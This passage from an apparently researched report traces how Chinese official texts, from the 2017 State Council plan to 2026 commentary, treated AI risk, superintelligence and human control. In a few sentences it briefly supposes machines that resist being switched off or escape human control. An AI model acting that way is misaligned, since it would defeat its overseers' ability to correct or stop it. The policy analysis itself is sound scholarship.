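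The two Bilibili videos do not fit neatly into a distinction between extinction as a safe topic and politics as a sensitive one, because their makers also left out material about dangerous machines. The first video may simply have stopped before reaching that material, since it covers the opening of a three-hour interview in order. The maker of the second told viewers to look up the missing ending themselves, which someone afraid of the subject would be unlikely to do. The Zhihu thread shows that rivalry with the United States was not taboo either. Many users complained that the forecast was biased against China, and some wanted Beijing to take a harder line on Taiwan or the United States. Presenting China as the injured party was safer than describing a plot against its rulers.

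### Cases that do not fit

The 2017 ban on live coverage of AlphaGo in Wuzhen doesn't fit the distinction, because a Go match involved neither the Party's record nor state surveillance. The ban probably resulted from Beijing's quarrel with Google, so a foreign company's involvement could also make an AI topic sensitive. None of the cases here involves public criticism of a named official, so the claim that such criticism would have been dangerous rests on general evidence that censors react to specific detail. Officials appear in the investigations that Ji and colleagues read, but mostly on the public's side. The story about taxi prices, for example, quotes a named Shanghai consumer protection official condemning the platforms.

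Some remarks about surveillance remained available, including Hawking's in Beijing and Feng Xiang's in Shanghai. However, Hawking did not name a country, and Feng credited China's street cameras with reducing violent crime.

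## What official documents said about AI risk before 2023

About two weeks before BabyQ disappeared from QQ, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Over the next four years, officials and their advisers wrote several more texts about what AI might do and how to govern it. Only one of the six texts below called for research on the risks of superintelligence, and it came from a state-backed laboratory, not the government.

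| Text | Who issued it | Strong or general AI | Superintelligence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once, ambiguously, in a list of research topics | No | No |
| Lecture to legislators, October 2018 | Tan Tieniu, as an invited expert | Yes, as a goal | No | Once, in a list of social problems |
| Politburo study session, October 2018 | Xinhua, reporting Xi Jinping | No | No | No |
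| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Beijing Academy of AI | Yes, as a risk to study | Yes, as a risk to study | No |
| Governance principles, June 2019 | The science ministry's expert committee | No | No | No |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | The same committee | No | No | No |

### The State Council's plan

The State Council finished its AI development plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Most of it concerns research, industry and national strength. A short passage on risk describes AI as a disruptive technology that might change employment, upset law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The State Council wanted to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", in DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). This wording was already official policy when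 Xi Jinping used the same three adjectives 15 months later.

The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan told regulators to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Bostrom or Zhao Tingyang would have put superintelligence among the long-term concerns, but the plan didn't mention it.

A keyword search of the Chinese text may give the opposite impression. The characters 强人工智能 (strong AI) appear repeatedly, but only because verbs meaning "strengthen", such as 加强, often come directly before 人工智能 (AI). 超级智能 (superintelligence) appears once, in a phrase about very large computing facilities. 通用人工智能 (general AI) also appears once, but the translators took "general" to describe mathematical models, not the AI.

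The State Council wanted machines that surpass people in some ways, and asked researchers for perception beyond human ability and for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" that learns and thinks at or above the human level. A hybrid system keeps a person involved in its decisions, which may be why the State Council saw no danger in this goal. It didn't discuss what would happen if the machine's part of the work became too fast or complicated for that person to check.

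The phrase closest to extreme risk is 机器人异化, which DigiChina translates as "robot alienation". The State Council listed it with safety supervision among the major problems that countries should study together. The drafters may have meant robots that turn against their makers, since 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marx, where something people have made comes to dominate them. Or they may have meant robots that estrange people from one another. They didn't define the phrase or return to it.

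In the plan's last paragraph, on "public opinion guidance", the State Council told officials to publicise progress in AI until its healthy development became a consensus across society, and to respond better to the social, ethical and legal challenges. It did not tell anyone to suppress fear of AI, though a nervous editor could have taken the paragraph as a reason to turn down gloomy articles. Over the next nine months, a government newspaper still recommended Han Song's novel about a murderous hospital ship, Zhou Zhihua warned against building strong AI, and Zhao published his essay on superintelligence.

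### What legislators heard

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured to the legislature's standing committee after its session of 26 October 2018, according to CCAS's *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*. He said that people in the "devil camp" thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might start a third world war. He then cited a February 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others, but it was about people using AI maliciously. He did not explain how a machine might become dangerous without a malicious user.

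Later in the lecture, Tan listed some popular misconceptions, including that robots would rule the world in 30 years with people as their slaves, and that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old child. He did not say whether robots might rule the world later than that. He said these misconceptions would harm the development of AI, and he wanted popular science to rid the public of its "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

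Tan called general AI, "also known as strong AI", the inevitable trend for the next generation of the technology, and human-level ability in every respect the field's "grand ultimate goal". The argument about superintelligence starts from a machine with that ability, which can then improve itself. Tan did not discuss that step, and he advised legislators not to expect human-level AI soon.

He used the word for loss of control in another sense, warning of "loss of control over security" (安全失控) first in a list that also included the loss of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy. In Chinese these are five matching four-character phrases, each containing 失 (loss), so style may have influenced his wording. His examples were a proposal in the European Parliament to treat advanced robots as "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot.

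Tan also told the legislators that China was behind on AI law. He cited foreign efforts for comparison, including the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up in California in 2017. Those principles call for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI, and for developing superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Tan mentioned neither point.

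### Xi Jinping and the word "controllable"

On 31 October 2018, within days of Tan's lecture, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the session. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu as saying that leaders also use these sessions to send signals to lower officials.

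In Xinhua's account, Xi mainly called for faster AI development. He compared AI to the goose that leads the flock and urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the technological frontier. He discussed risk near the end, after public services and smart cities. He asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, protect both the public and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", and then called for more research on legal, ethical and social issues.

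The English versions make this sound like a change since 2017, when the translators wrote "safe" instead of "secure". The Chinese word, 安全, covers both and can describe a machine that doesn't hurt anybody or a country that is safe from its enemies.

"Controllable" (可控) is just as broad. In the same speech, Xi wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Tan had called for an "independent and controllable" system of innovation after an American ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE showed how much China depended on foreign chips and software. In that sense, a technology is controllable if a foreign government can't cut off the supply. But Xi used the word alongside the people's interests and national security, so he probably meant that the authorities should be able to manage AI's effects. Both engineers worried about machines that resist being switched off and manufacturers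 seeking subsidies for Chinese chips could have quoted him.

Xi had made AI risk in general a concern of the top leadership, but had not mentioned advanced AI or the possibility of people losing control of it. Fear of machines surpassing people was in any case most common on Zhihu before 2018.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of AI released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. The last of the 15 principles, headed "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on "the potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also recommends considering strategic designs to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

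Two other principles address the same danger. One calls on developers to keep improving the "controllability of AI systems". Here the word clearly refers to the AI itself, whereas Xi's sentence was ambiguous. The other calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", which implies that such a race can be prevented. Lin Longnian, by contrast, had told Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2017 that competition between countries left China no choice but to press on.

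The drafters wanted more research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down or refrain from building anything, and didn't mention extinction. TechNode (2019) complained that the principles lacked concrete steps, but noted that they even acknowledged the risks of superintelligence, and found more substance in them than in the recent principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The principles' official standing is unclear. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and no ministry issued the text or had to act on it. However, Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, reports that the science ministry and the Beijing city government backed the laboratory, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also describes the laboratory as government-backed. Peking University, Tsinghua and two institutes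 of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all state institutions, endorsed the principles on the day of their release, as did an industry alliance.

This makes it harder to say when official endorsement began. If endorsement means a statement by the top leadership, it was still four years away in 2020. But a researcher studying superintelligence could already cite a document backed by the country's two most famous universities, and a censor who deleted an article on the subject would have been suppressing discussion of a topic that state institutions wanted people to investigate. The call for research reaches the promoted grade if one counts the academy as a state body, and comes very close if one doesn't.

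The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published its principles in English, and a German data protection journal reprinted them in October 2019 as *Beijing AI Principles*. Foreign readers may well have influenced the wording of the passage, but that doesn't explain why two of the academy's leaders later recommended Stuart Russell's book to Chinese readers, or why Zeng was still warning about superintelligence in 2026.

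### Vaguer words from the science ministry's committee

On 17 June 2019, just over three weeks after the Beijing text, the science ministry's committee of experts on AI governance issued eight principles for the whole country. The last one ends with a call for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and for ensuring that AI always moves in a direction that benefits society, in DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019).

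This is very close to the Beijing principle, with the same two steps in the same order. The committee, of which Zeng was also a member, used a phrase that can include superintelligence without implying that anyone will build it, so experts who disagreed about whether that was possible could all sign it. The committee may also have thought the word "superintelligence" too close to science fiction for a national document. The word can't have been forbidden, since the ministry's own laboratory had just released a text that used it.

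The committee was also more specific than Xi about control. It asked for systems that people can audit, supervise and trace, and that outsiders can't easily tamper with. These properties are useful in any machine, and engineers could start working on them with 2019 systems.

That October the vice-minister of science, Li Meng, and a vice-mayor of Beijing opened the Beijing academy's annual conference. Li presented the national principles as China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). The ministry was clearly on good terms with the academy, which had named superintelligence, but the national principles did not mention it.

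The same committee issued its ethical norms for AI on 25 September 2021. These again left out strong AI and superintelligence, but they went further on control than any earlier text from the ministry's side. Under the norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and suspend a system's operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. The committee was probably thinking of ordinary services such as recommendation algorithms, and it treated stopping a system as a matter of having the right to do so. It did not address the concern that a superintelligent system could prevent engineers from switching it off.

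### After April 2023

The Politburo returned to the subject on 28 April 2023, when it called for attention to the development of general AI, a good environment for innovation, and the prevention of risks. In 2018, Xi had not mentioned general AI and risk in the same sentence. The published summary of the 2023 meeting mentioned the subject only briefly and did not specify the risks, so the change from earlier official statements was less sharp than the date suggests.

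The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced that October, was more explicit, calling for AI to always remain under human control, as the expert committee had two years earlier. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in "the age of superintelligence", gives the date of the foreign ministry's version as 20 October 2023. The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The first was in 2018, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

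Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They argue that international events in 2023, including the British government's AI safety summit, made AI safety a legitimate policy question. They suspect that the Party supported the country's new AI safety body in 2025 largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Economic growth remained the higher priority.

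In February 2026 Zeng discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* commentator. Some leading scientists had supported an open letter calling for a ban on developing it. Zeng said that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because the machine's abilities would amplify it. He doubted that the usual way of teaching models human values, having people rate their answers, would work on such a system. He wanted AI development to slow down, and he said the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development.

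China Daily printed excerpts with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own. But the scientist who drafted the 2019 call for research was now explaining the danger to a commentator from the Party's main newspaper.

### The combined timeline

In the table below, the first stage ends with the State Council's plan and the second with the Politburo's April 2023 meeting. The official column includes only published texts, because private instructions, like the oral orders about AlphaGo in May 2017, usually leave no date to record.

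| Stage | Date | Official or semi-official text | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these texts | June 2014 | – | Government newspaper asks roboticists about Hawking's warning |
| | January–April 2015 | – | Huang's essay; Urban's essay in Chinese; Musk at Boao; Jiang in *Wenhui Daily* |
| | March 2016 | – | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| | April–early July 2017 | – | Hawking's Beijing lecture; Ke Jie's defeat; Harari in Beijing |
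| After the plan, before the leadership's cue | 20 July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | – |
| | August 2017 | – | Tencent removes two chatbots |
| | January–April 2018 | – | Zhou on strong AI; Zhao on superintelligence |
| | October 2018 | Tan's lecture; Xi's speech | Liu Cixin on AI's control over people |
| | February 2019 | – | *The Wandering Earth* |
| | May–June 2019 | Beijing AI Principles; national principles | Han Shuifa on the risk of extermination |
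| | August 2019 | – | Musk debates Ma |
| | 2021 | Ethical norms (September) | Huang's paper on the risks of general AI |
| | 2022 | – | Musk in the internet regulator's magazine |
| After the cue | April 2023 | Politburo names general AI and risk | – |
| | October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | – |
| | April 2025 | Second Politburo study session on AI | Chinese summaries of *AI 2027* |
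| | February 2026 | – | *People's Daily* commentator interviews Zeng |

The State Council finished its AI development plan on 8 July 2017, the same day that Yu Hai and Jiang Xiaoyuan discussed human extinction before an audience of 300 in Shanghai. By then Chinese newspapers had been printing warnings about human extinction for three years. The State Council almost certainly knew about these warnings, and the plan's phrase "robot alienation" may reflect them.
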